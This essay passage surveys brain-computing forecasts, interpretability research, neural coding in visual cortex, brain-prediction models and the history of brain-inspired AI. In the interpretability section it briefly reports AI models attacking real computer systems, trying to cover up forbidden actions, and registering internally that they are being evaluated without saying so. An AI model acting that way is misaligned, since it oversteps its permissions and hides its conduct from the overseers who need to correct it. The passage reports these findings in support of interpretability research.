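If computing power is to AI what engine power was to flight, forecasters need to know how much computing power a brain has. Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra both published reports on this in 2020 while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the ideas under investigation there could be summarised as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Cotra's report dealt with "AI soon".

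Carlsmith concluded in a 2020 report that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He saw a less than 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10²¹. Cotra then estimated how much computing it would take to train such software. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ while growing up, which was the basis of her lowest estimate. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, covered all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution. She gave most weight to figures in between. After allowing for cheaper computers, better algorithms and more spending, she estimated a 50 per cent chance that "transformative" AI, with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's, would arrive by about 2050.

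Nobody has measured the brain well enough to check Carlsmith's estimate. Training runs passed 10²⁴ operations by 2022 without producing human-level AI, so a human childhood's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of the time. The high figure, Cotra's total for evolution, looks much further from the truth. By outside estimates, the largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 200 trillion times less, and language models could already write software and solve hard mathematical problems. In 2022 Cotra changed her own forecast to an earlier date, 2040, and progress since then makes even that look cautious.

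The networks are still small compared with the brain. Kokotajlo put the largest network of 2021 at a thousandth of the brain's size. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to research on the insides of AI models, reports that modern networks have trillions of weights, compared with about 100 trillion synapses in a brain. The comparison is crude, because a synapse may do more than a weight, but it suggests that size alone has not been the main obstacle.

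Forecasts based on computing power were not necessarily optimistic. Cotra's original date was 2050, five years later than the date Allen and Greaves had considered far too early. Unlike them, she could revise her forecast as results from training runs came in, without waiting for any discovery about the brain.

### Programs that nobody can explain

This method produces programs that people do not understand. AI researchers can see every simulated neuron and connection in a model, which neuroscientists cannot do with a human brain. The AI researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but failed. According to *God Help Us*, they had more success in 2023 by looking for combinations, so that neurons 1 and 2 firing together might represent a cat, while 1 and 3 represented a chair. But methods that had worked on small models often failed on large ones. A combination labelled "God"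 might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

Complete wiring diagrams of the brain may not show neuroscientists how it works. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* notes that engineers know every connection and weight in ChatGPT, but this has not brought any immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

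For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that the team had shifted its focus towards safety work likely to produce results within about 18 months, because a complete account had proved difficult and the practical need had become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

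Anthropic's researchers have had more success at translating a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training the two together makes the descriptions more informative. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model's activity sometimes indicated that it was being evaluated when its written output did not mention this. Such descriptions can reveal what information is present, but not the steps by which the model uses it. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods that inspect a model's internal activity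 directly.

There is also evidence that models may be easier to understand than researchers feared. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* discusses October 2026 work by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire. In a preliminary study of a model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of the neuron responses had one main function. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but does not expect it to solve interpretability soon. Even a complete list of those functions would not explain how thousands of neurons work together to prove a theorem, and neuroscientists have much the same problem with the cortex.

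*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay about Cammarata's work, points out that people ran steam engines for a long time before they understood the mechanics. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained what limits an engine's efficiency. But a mine owner could judge an engine by whether the water was going down, while people investigating an AI model's misconduct need to know why it acted as it did, and they often cannot tell from its behaviour.

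## How much is understood about the way brains encode what they sense

Machine learning may make a theory of the brain unnecessary, but people who think one is essential also claim that neuroscientists are nowhere near having it. The senses are a good test of that claim because an experimenter can control what an animal sees or hears while recording from its neurons. One of the most studied parts of the brain is the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. If neuroscientists do not understand V1, they are unlikely to understand the areas that handle language or planning.

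### Rate, timing and population codes

The British neurobiologist Edgar Adrian isolated sensory neurons from frogs and eels and found that they fired faster as a stimulus grew stronger, up to about 200 spikes a second. This is a rate code, in which only the number of spikes in a given period carries information. It tolerates errors, because one missing spike hardly changes the count, but it is slow. In Scientific American, Horgan compares it to communicating only by humming at different pitches.

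In a timing code, when a neuron fires also matters. Horgan's example is a pair of spike trains, 010101 and 100011, in which each digit represents a short slice of time and a 1 marks a spike. Both contain three spikes, so they mean the same thing in a rate code, but they can mean different things in a timing code. Six slices allow seven possible spike counts but 64 possible patterns, so a neuron could send up to 6 bits with a timing code in the time it takes to send at most 2.8 bits with a rate code.

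The extra capacity is useful only if neurons fire precisely enough and other cells can detect the pattern. Both are clearly true in some circuits, such as those a barn owl uses to find a mouse in the dark. The owl relies partly on comparing when a sound reaches each ear, and its neurons preserve differences far shorter than a thousandth of a second. The case is less clear in the prefrontal cortex, which helps with decisions. Neurons there fire on average only once or twice a second. A person may make a simple choice in half a second, and in that time a cell that fires twice a second produces about one spike, too few to estimate a rate. Either the timing of that spike matters or other cells combine the spikes of many neurons.

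A population code combines the responses of many neurons. Colour vision is an example. Most people have three types of cone cell in their eyes, each most sensitive to a different range of wavelengths. A single cone can respond in the same way to dim light at the wavelength it is most sensitive to and to brighter light at another, so the brain has to compare the three types to identify colour. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026), a single neuron almost never accounts for a behaviour or a computation by itself. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* describes an experiment in which monkeys had to compare two stimuli shown one after the other. The same prefrontal neurons took part in both the pattern of activity for what the monkey had seen and the pattern for when it had seen it.

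Population codes differ in how many neurons are active at once. Suppose 100 neurons can each be on or off. If each object has its own neuron, they can represent 100 objects. If exactly three neurons are on at a time, they can represent 161,700, and if any combination is allowed, about 10³⁰. But when half the neurons are active for every object, the patterns are hard for other cells to distinguish. A sparse code, with only a few active neurons, is a compromise between capacity and ease of reading. It might also explain why Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried found neurons in epilepsy patients that responded to pictures of particular people, such as Bill Clinton. They could sample only a tiny fraction of each brain, so they would have been very lucky to find the only Clinton neuron. There are probably many, each of which also responds to things that nobody thought to show the patient.

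Neuroscientists therefore know of examples of all three codes, and one circuit can use more than one. They have no general rule for predicting which code an unfamiliar circuit will use.

### Why V1 might respond to edges

In 1961 the Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow suggested that sensory neurons encode their input in a way that removes redundancy, so that the brain uses as few spikes as possible on what it could have predicted. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. If five of them have brightness 100, 101, 100, 150 and 151, sending the first value and then the changes, 1, −1, 50 and 1, can take fewer spikes than sending all five values, because most of the changes are small. Many cells in the retina similarly compare the light at one spot with the light around it, so they respond weakly to a blank wall and strongly to its edge.

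This theory, efficient coding, can make exact predictions. A cell with a limited range of responses should use every part of that range equally often. If half the contrasts in an animal's surroundings are below a certain level, the cell should give half its maximum response at that level. In 1981 Simon Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes, calculated the ideal response curve from them, and found that cells in a blowfly's visual system matched it closely. In Marr's terms, Laughlin had explained the cells by identifying the problem they solve.

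Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied a related idea to V1 in 1996. They cut small patches from photographs of natural scenes and had a computer learn a set of features, themselves small images, that it could add together in different strengths to rebuild any patch. The computer searched for the features and strengths that minimised

*E* = Σₓ [*I*(x) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ(x)]² + *λ* Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ).

Here *I*(x) is the brightness of the patch at point x, *φ*ᵢ is a feature and *a*ᵢ is its strength, which stands for the activity of one model neuron. The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch, and the second is a penalty for activity, weighted by *λ*.

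The shape of the penalty *S* makes the code sparse. Suppose the computer can rebuild a patch equally well from one feature at strength 1 or from four features at strength 0.5. If the penalty is the sum of the squares of the strengths, it is 1 for both solutions, since 4 × 0.25 = 1, so it favors neither. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths themselves, one of the penalties that Olshausen and Field tried, it is 1 for the single feature and 2 for the four. This penalty therefore favors features that can each account for a lot of a patch alone.

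In natural scenes, those features are edges. An object's outline changes the brightness along a whole line of points together, and a feature shaped like a short piece of edge can account for all of them. After many patches, the model's features had become small stripes at various positions, angles and widths, although it had not been programmed to detect edges. The stripes looked much like the preferred stimuli of V1's simple cells, which fire when a bar or edge at a particular angle crosses a particular spot. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had discovered these cells in cats in the late 1950s.

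The result suggests a reason for V1's design, but it is weaker evidence that V1 uses a sparse code, because networks trained for other tasks, such as recognising objects, also learn edge detectors. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* describes a harder test on macaque monkeys. Sparse coding can also learn shapes more complicated than edges, and models that started from these shapes predicted the responses of V1 neurons much better than models that started from standard edge filters. The improvement was largest for neurons that respond most to complex patterns. In a summary of his research, Olshausen wrote that such models account for many properties of simple cells, and that he was trying to extend them to V2 and V4, the areas that process V1's output.

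### How much of V1 the models explain

In a 2005 paper called "How Close Are We to Understanding V1?", Olshausen and Field estimated that about 85 per cent of what V1 does remained unexplained. They reckoned that researchers had properly studied about 40 per cent of V1's neurons, since electrodes tend to miss small cells and cells that rarely fire. For those neurons, the available models explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in responses under natural conditions. Multiplying the two figures means the models accounted for 12 to 16 per cent of V1's function. This is a rough estimate, and it assumes that the models explain nothing about neurons that nobody has recorded.

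Better recordings and artificial neural networks have since raised both numbers, at least in mice. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, recorded 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice as they looked at tens of thousands of photographs. They showed 500 of the photographs ten times each to measure how repeatable each neuron's response was. A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next, and a model that receives only the picture cannot predict that variation. If 4 out of 10 units of a neuron's total variation depend on the picture and a model predicts 3 of them, it has explained 75 per cent of the explainable variation but only 30 per cent of the total.

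By this measure, Du and colleagues' best network explained 73 per cent in mice, compared with 31 per cent for a classic model that applies a single filter to the picture and then a simple curve. In recordings of 166 neurons from two monkeys, whose vision is much more like ours, the team's networks explained 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the previous best model of the same data.

Only 14,504 of the mouse neurons, or 49 per cent, responded reliably enough to include in the test. Olshausen and Field's calculation with these figures is 0.49 × 0.73, which gives about 36 per cent explained and 64 per cent unexplained. The comparison with 2005 is loose, because the species and methods differ and some of the excluded neurons may just have been hard to record. Some of the unpredictable part of a response also reflects the animal's own behaviour rather than noise, and a model of pictures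 leaves that behaviour out. But even in a favourable experiment with still photographs, a large part of V1's activity has no good model.

The successful models were also simpler than expected, with two layers of processing nearly enough. In mice, the score rose from 61 per cent with one layer to 71 with two and 73 with three, and a fourth added nothing. The previous best monkey model had five layers. Du and colleagues then built a tiny model for each neuron, using 16 shared filters in the first layer and, on average, 32 more in the second for a mouse neuron but only 7 for a monkey neuron. These models are small enough to study, and the team used them to investigate how a neuron can respond to a texture, such as gravel, wherever its stones lie. In these models, most of this ability appeared at the last step, when the neuron added up its inputs over an area, whereas textbook accounts suggest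 that it builds up gradually from layer to layer.

### Neuroscience's methods tried on a computer chip

Neuroscientists cannot easily check whether their methods explain the brain correctly, because nobody knows the right explanation. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested those methods on a machine whose workings are fully known, the MOS 6502 processor. The chip ran the Apple I, and a virtually identical version ran Atari games. Others had already photographed it, traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors and built an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and a transistor switching on as the equivalent of a neuron's spike.

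An engineering student learns that such a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. It then fetches the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods would produce anything like this description.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
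| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and some stopped only one game | Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add, and none is specific to a game |
| Relating each transistor's activity to screen brightness | A few strong preferences for certain levels | These transistors do not directly control brightness |
| Comparing activity across transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | The simple interactions that produce the pattern |
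| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences between parts | Other influences, including an obvious one on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Matches to the chip's clock and to its signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip uses those signals to carry out instructions |

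Many of the results look like published findings about brains, and several are true. But nobody could put them together to recover the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had a complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor. Their simulation also ran the games perfectly without explaining how the processor works, which is the kind of success advocates of brain copying hope for.

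The comparison between a chip and a brain is imperfect. A brain has many types of cell and can often work around the loss of a single cell, whereas one missing transistor may stop a processor completely. Jonas and Kording also watched the chip only while the games were starting up, with nobody playing. They accept that they might have learned more by making it repeat one operation, such as an addition, although experimenters can rarely isolate a single operation in a brain. Neuroscientists also do more than collect data and analyse it by standard methods. Hubel and Wiesel varied what their cats saw, and Barlow started from the problem the eye has to solve. Jonas and Kording note that somebody with the right idea of a system's structure could test that idea fairly easily. Their experiment is a strong argument against expecting enough data to produce an explanation by itself, but not against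 using a good hypothesis to look for one.

### Networks trained on brain recordings

Several teams have recently used neural foundation models, large artificial networks trained on brain recordings, to predict how nerve cells or brain regions will respond. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons from the visual cortex of 14 mice as they watched videos, including *Mad Max* (Weiler, *Building AI simulations of the human brain*). The team trained the shared part of its network on about 66,000 of those neurons, from eight mice, using more than 900 minutes of video.

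The network has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eye to compute what the mouse could see. Another takes in the mouse's walking speed and pupil width, which are signs of how alert it is. The core, by far the largest part, combines this information with the picture to produce a set of visual features. The last part predicts each neuron's activity by adding up the features at one place in the picture, with different weights for each neuron.

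To model a new mouse, Wang and colleagues kept the core fixed and fitted only the other three parts. With less than 30 minutes of recordings, this model was as accurate as a network trained on more than an hour of recordings from one mouse alone. It also predicted responses to moving dots, flashing dots and noise patterns, although it had trained only on ordinary videos. For neurons that respond much more strongly to edges at a particular angle, the angle it predicted was typically within 4 degrees of the one measured in the living animal.

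Wang and colleagues measured their model's accuracy by correlation, corrected for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. In one mouse, whose brain tissue other researchers later mapped in fine detail, the model scored between 0.58 and 0.76 for the typical neuron on new videos, depending on the recording session. Squaring those scores gives the share of predictable variation that the model captured, about 34 to 58 per cent. This is lower than Du and colleagues' 73 per cent, but responses to videos are harder to predict than responses to still pictures, and Du and colleagues tested only neurons that responded reliably.

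Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, predicts functional magnetic resonance imaging scans of human brains (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). These scans measure changes in blood flow, which lag several seconds behind the activity of neurons. To predict a person's response to a film, TRIBE v2 uses three existing AI models to process the film's pictures, sound and words. According to *RABBiT* (2026), an eight-layer network then combines the results and predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the cortex, once a second. *RABBiT* also presents a later model that predicts responses to speech more accurately than TRIBE v2.

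The data came from 720 people and more than 1,000 hours of scanning, but the team trained the model on only 25 of them and kept the other 695 for testing. On the clearest recordings, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of a typical member of the group. This is impressive, although the gap is partly due to noise in each person's scan. A correlation of 0.4 means that TRIBE v2 explained about 16 per cent of the total variation in the average response. Some of the rest is noise, so the model captured a larger share of the predictable signal, but we can't tell from these figures how much larger.

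d'Ascoli and colleagues also repeated classic experiments on the model. Simulated responses to pictures of faces, places, bodies and writing were strongest in the brain areas that neuroscientists had already linked to each. Accuracy kept rising as the team added training data, with no sign of levelling off. But the model has no sense of touch, smell or balance, and it treats the brain as a passive observer. Its makers told IBM's *The brain in the machine* that scientists still have to test any new prediction by experiment.

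These models cannot show which code neurons use. Wang and colleagues typically took about six images of the brain a second, so each covered around 160 milliseconds. If each time slice in Horgan's example lasted five milliseconds, both spike trains would fit in one image and look the same. A brain scan is much slower and averages over huge numbers of neurons. A model could predict either kind of recording perfectly without revealing whether spike timing matters.

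On the other hand, Wang and colleagues' core transfers easily to new mice, which is evidence against Allen and Greaves's argument that evolution and experience shaped every circuit separately. If they were right, what the network learned from eight mice should have been much less useful for the next one. The Transmitter draws a similar conclusion from several such models, suggesting that different brains share something like an alphabet and a grammar. So far, the evidence comes mostly from animals doing similar things, with recordings from the same or related regions.

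### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, argue that these models do not yet explain much. Their main example is the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who predicted the planets' movements well using epicycles, small circular paths added to larger ones, though the planets follow no such paths. In a recent experiment with a similar result, researchers trained AI models on orbits generated from Newton's laws. The models predicted orbits accurately but failed at related physics problems, so they had apparently not learned the laws, even though the laws are simple.

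Serre and Pavlick apply the argument to Wang and colleagues' model of mouse neurons and to Centaur, which predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald, in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*, "You can't explain one black box with another black box." The mouse model's internal numbers contain some information about the types of neuron it imitates. A simple program using only those numbers could pick the right type out of 11 about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance. Serre and Pavlick reply that this does not reveal how the circuits compute. Centaur sometimes predicted choices accurately without a description of the task, by picking up patterns in earlier choices. People doing the task could not have made their choices that way.

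Models can also predict brain activity correctly for the wrong reasons. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes a language model that had learned only from written text but could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. The model encoded the length of written words, and longer words usually contain more sounds. When Toneva's team removed the information about word length, the predictions stopped working. The team could spot the mistake because scientists already know a good deal about the auditory cortex. They might have missed it in a less familiar area.

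Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) reports an even more direct test. Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel created artificial data from rules they had chosen, then fitted flexible models to the data. Some of the models that predicted best were the furthest from the true rules. They then fitted models to separate samples and kept only the features the models shared, because the real rules, unlike the noise, are the same in every sample. This recovered the correct rules, so the problem has at least a partial solution.

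The best argument for prediction is that an accurate model makes new experiments possible. Dan Yamins, a Stanford researcher interviewed by Weiler, hopes to use one to work out where to aim the magnetic pulses that doctors use to treat depression. He also says that when a network trained to do a job, such as recognising objects, happens to resemble part of the brain, the resemblance suggests a theory that this part may have evolved to do the same job. A network trained on brain recordings may fit the data better, but it does not come with such a theory.

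Serre and Pavlick want researchers to find out how these models work and then look for the same mechanisms in the brain. In some language models, for example, adding one fixed pattern to the activity for "good" produces "bad", and adding another produces "bueno", the Spanish word. The same additions work for other words. If human brains store meanings in this way, the difference between the activity for "good" and "bad" should resemble the difference for other pairs of opposites, and neuroscientists can check whether it does. Researchers can already examine how Du and colleagues' small models of V1 make their predictions, and learn from them.

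A larger model might be accurate but useless as an explanation. The Transmitter compares this danger to Jorge Luis Borges's story about a map as big as the empire it showed, which nobody could use. Newton's laws are short enough to teach to a child, but there may be no description that short of what a model with millions of numbers has learned about the brain.

In November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault, who had each examined claims about simulated flies earlier that year. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they argued about whether models that predict brain activity will help to explain it, and whether explaining it also requires modelling the body. Meta, Stanford, the brain-implant company Neuralink and others released or started building such models in 2026, and several teams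 are spending tens of millions of dollars on them.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues for including the body. A brain receives signals only through sense organs and acts only through muscles and other parts of the body, and how an animal moves determines what it senses next. Removing the part of Wang and colleagues' network that tracks the eye reduced accuracy by only 2.3 per cent, and removing the part that tracks walking and pupil size reduced it by 2.8 per cent. But the mice were running on a treadmill with their heads fixed, and nothing they did changed the film, so these results cannot show how much the body matters when an animal is hunting or escaping. Adding a body does not guarantee an explanation, as Brunton's own team demonstrated when they made a virtual fly walk with a worm's connectome.

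### Whether progress has braked

The 2014 essay collection *The Future of the Brain* is a useful check on Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, because leading neuroscientists set out their plans in it and invited readers to judge them a decade later. Mineault (2026) did so in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*.

He found that the plans to collect data had largely succeeded. The Allen Institute has published, for free, the atlases it promised of the brain's cell types, its connections and the responses of its sensory areas. Researchers reached some goals by different methods from those they had proposed. The Human Brain Project did much worse. Its leader, Markram, lost his position in 2015, and the project moved partly towards building software and databases for other researchers. Matteo Carandini had warned in the same book that filling a huge simulation with subcellular details,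 most of them unknown, was unlikely to reveal what the circuits compute.

Mineault also concludes that turning discoveries into treatments is still hard, that most methods of analysing data have changed little, and that people are very bad at predicting technologies that improve exponentially. His review is better evidence about tools than about theories. An institute can plan and fund an atlas and know when it is finished, but nobody can plan when someone will have an idea like Barlow's.

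Neuroscientists are clearly gathering data at an accelerating rate, but progress in predicting V1 responses has been steadier. Models explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in well-studied neurons' responses in 2005 and 56 per cent in monkeys in 2025, an average gain of about one percentage point a year. This rate is very approximate because the figures come from different experiments, but it is closer to Linden's straight line than to Kurzweil's exponential curve. Progress does not appear to be slowing either, and the better models of V1 have fewer layers than the ones they replaced. However, Du and colleagues did find some of the variety that Allen and Greaves expected, since each neuron's model learned its own features and these did not fall into neat groups.

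AI may speed up progress, but The Transmitter's *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together* argues that the first foundation models depended on years of work to make data from different laboratories compatible, and that AI cannot do this work for neuroscientists. There is less sign of a general theory. The NIH BRAIN Initiative (2025), the main American programme for developing tools to study the brain, listed unifying principles of brain function among its future goals. The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (December 2026) introduced a debate between two neuroscientists and a philosopher about whether brains compute at all.

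## How much AI owes to brain science

Engineers had no finished theory of the brain to base AI on, and there still isn't one, but in the early years they clearly borrowed pieces of brain science as they appeared. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described simplified neurons that switch on when their inputs pass a threshold, and showed that networks of them could carry out logical operations. According to The Transmitter, their paper was the only one von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for the modern computer. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, a network that learned to sort patterns by changing the strengths of its connections. Nearly all modern AI still stores what it learns in connection strengths.

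The usual next example is the convolutional network, for years the standard program for recognising pictures. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) lists it with the perceptron among designs inspired by the brain. The convolutional network is the best test of how much AI owes to brain science because its history runs from experiments on animals to a working product.

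### From a cat's cortex to a postal code reader

In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel described a second type of cell in V1. Unlike simple cells, which respond only to an edge in one spot, these complex cells respond to an edge at the right angle anywhere within a larger area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in slightly different places, and fires if any of them does.

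Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, used both ideas in a 1980 program called the Neocognitron. Its layers alternate between two types of unit. The first type detects a feature, such as a short stroke, in one small part of the picture. The second responds if any of several neighbouring units has detected that feature. Later layers repeat the pattern with larger combinations, such as two strokes that meet at a corner, until the last layer responds to a whole digit. Each pair of layers discards a little information about position, so the program could recognise a digit that had moved or changed shape slightly.

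Fukushima also made every unit in a group look for the same feature in a different place. Samuel Gershman (2024) points out in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that this simplification did not come from the experiments. Hubel and Wiesel had reported in 1959 that the areas simple cells responded to varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field in width. In 1974 they showed that these areas grow larger away from the centre of gaze. V1 therefore does not repeat one set of detectors across the whole visual field.

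The simplification was very useful. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. Its first layer had 768 units, each connected to a square of 25 pixels. If every unit had learned separately, the layer would have needed 768 × 25 = 19,200 connection weights. Instead, the units formed 12 groups that each shared one set of weights, so 12 × 25 = 300 were enough. A network with fewer weights to learn needs fewer examples, and this one misread only about 5 per cent of the digits it had not seen.

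LeCun's team trained the 1989 network by backpropagation, a method drawn more from calculus than from biology. Francis Crick complained that year that backpropagation was unrealistic as an account of the brain, because it seemed to require neurons to send detailed error signals backwards along their output fibres. The network's layout was loosely based on the visual cortex, but its weight sharing conflicted with how the cortex works, and its learning method had no known equivalent there.

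### AlexNet and the vision transformer

Convolutional networks became the standard in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. Programs had to label photographs using 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent.

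AlexNet's design was close to LeCun's, but the network was far bigger. It had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. AlexNet's makers added one feature from biology, in which strongly active units dampen others at the same position, much as some neurons inhibit their neighbours. This lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. Two years later, researchers at Oxford found that the feature made no difference in their network and left it out.

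A resemblance to the brain can also be a coincidence. Dropout, another technique used in AlexNet, switches off random units during training so that none can rely too heavily on the others. The Transmitter lists it among the ideas inspired by neuroscience, because it resembles the way synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal. But Hinton has said the idea came to him at his bank, which kept moving its tellers around. He supposed this made it harder for them to conspire to commit fraud.

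In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and his colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of the features based on the visual cortex. It cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares and handles them like the words of a sentence. At each layer, a mechanism called attention compares every square with every other and sets how much information to take from each. Suppose a square scores 2 against one square and 0 against another. The computer raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 and 1, and divides each result by their total. The first of these two squares supplies 88 per cent of the information and the second 12 per cent.

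The scores, and therefore the percentages, change from picture to picture, whereas the connection strengths in a convolutional network stay fixed once training is over. A transformer calculates the scores by multiplying two patterns of activity together, which The Transmitter calls awkward to do with neurons. It adds that the mechanism has little to do with what cognitive neuroscientists mean by attention, such as concentrating on one voice because it matters to the listener.

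A vision transformer can compare opposite corners of a picture in its first layer, but it has to learn which squares of the picture are next to each other, so it needs more training data. When Dosovitskiy's team trained their models on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the models did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks. With 300 million photographs, they did slightly better than the best convolutional networks, and their first guess was right 88.55 per cent of the time. The convolutional structure borrowed from the cortex had therefore substituted for data, which was useful when labelled pictures were scarce. This is roughly what one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson.

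### Reward learning and dopamine

In machine vision, the biological finding came first and the program followed. The order was different for learning from reward. In 1988 Sutton published a full account of temporal-difference learning, a method that improves a prediction by comparing it with a slightly later one. The error is

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now).

Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived, *V* is the total future reward the program expects from a given situation, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the program moves *V*(now) part of the way towards the better estimate.

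Suppose a light comes on at random moments and a drop of juice, worth 1, always follows. For simplicity, *γ* is 1 and the program corrects half of each error. The light's value starts at 0, so the first drop of juice produces an error of 1 and the light's value rises to 0.5. The next time, the light itself produces an error of 0.5, because it raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5, and the juice produces an error of only 0.5. After many repetitions, the light produces an error of 1 and the juice produces none. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1.

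In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded the same pattern in monkeys, from neurons that release dopamine. The neurons fired when the monkeys got unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a light predicted juice, the neurons fired at the light instead, and they briefly stopped firing if the juice did not come. Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Sejnowski recognised this as a temporal-difference error, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague published the best-known account in 1997. By then Gerald Tesauro of IBM had used temporal-difference learning to train a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best human players.

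However, Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto had taken a close interest in animal learning from the start. Gershman tested how much this helped by comparing their 1981 and 1990 accounts of how animals learn to associate signals with rewards. Both relied on largely the same experiments, but only the second used the temporal-difference method. Gershman argues that if the experiments had been enough to suggest the method, Sutton and Barto could have found it in 1981. They first had to work out exactly what problem a learner faces.

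The argument is convincing about neuroscience but less so about psychology, which was the source of many of the problems Sutton and Barto were trying to solve. This matters because Good and Allen both wrote about understanding human thought, which need not involve studying neurons. But experiments on how animals learn to expect food fall far short of a theory of human cognition.

The same thing happened again. In 2017 DeepMind researchers designed programs that predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. In 2020 DeepMind and a Harvard laboratory reported that dopamine neurons in mice seem to do something similar, with some cells responding as if they were predicting larger rewards than others. Gershman calls such agreement convergence, and thinks it is a better guide than inspiration. When engineers invent a method and neuroscientists later find signs of it in the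 brain, both have some reason to think they are on the right track.

### The dispute over credit

In a 2017 review, "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence", Hassabis and three colleagues argued that AI owes a large debt to brain science. They wrote that studying the brain can suggest new methods and provide evidence that an existing method is worth pursuing. One of their examples was experience replay, in which a program stores past events and learns from them again later, as DeepMind's Atari-playing system did. They traced it to theories of how the brain's memory systems work together. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described the technique in 1992, two years before the best-known experiment showing that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, replays the day's activity in sleeping rats.

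In 2023 Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and many co-authors called neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI and asked for more investment in combining the two. He remembers computational neuroscience and artificial neural networks as practically one field when he was a graduate student in the late 1980s. But he told Paul Middlebrooks in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024) that transformers are "almost a counter-example". He says they look very little like anything he expects to find in a brain, and he attributes their success to how well they suit current graphics chips.

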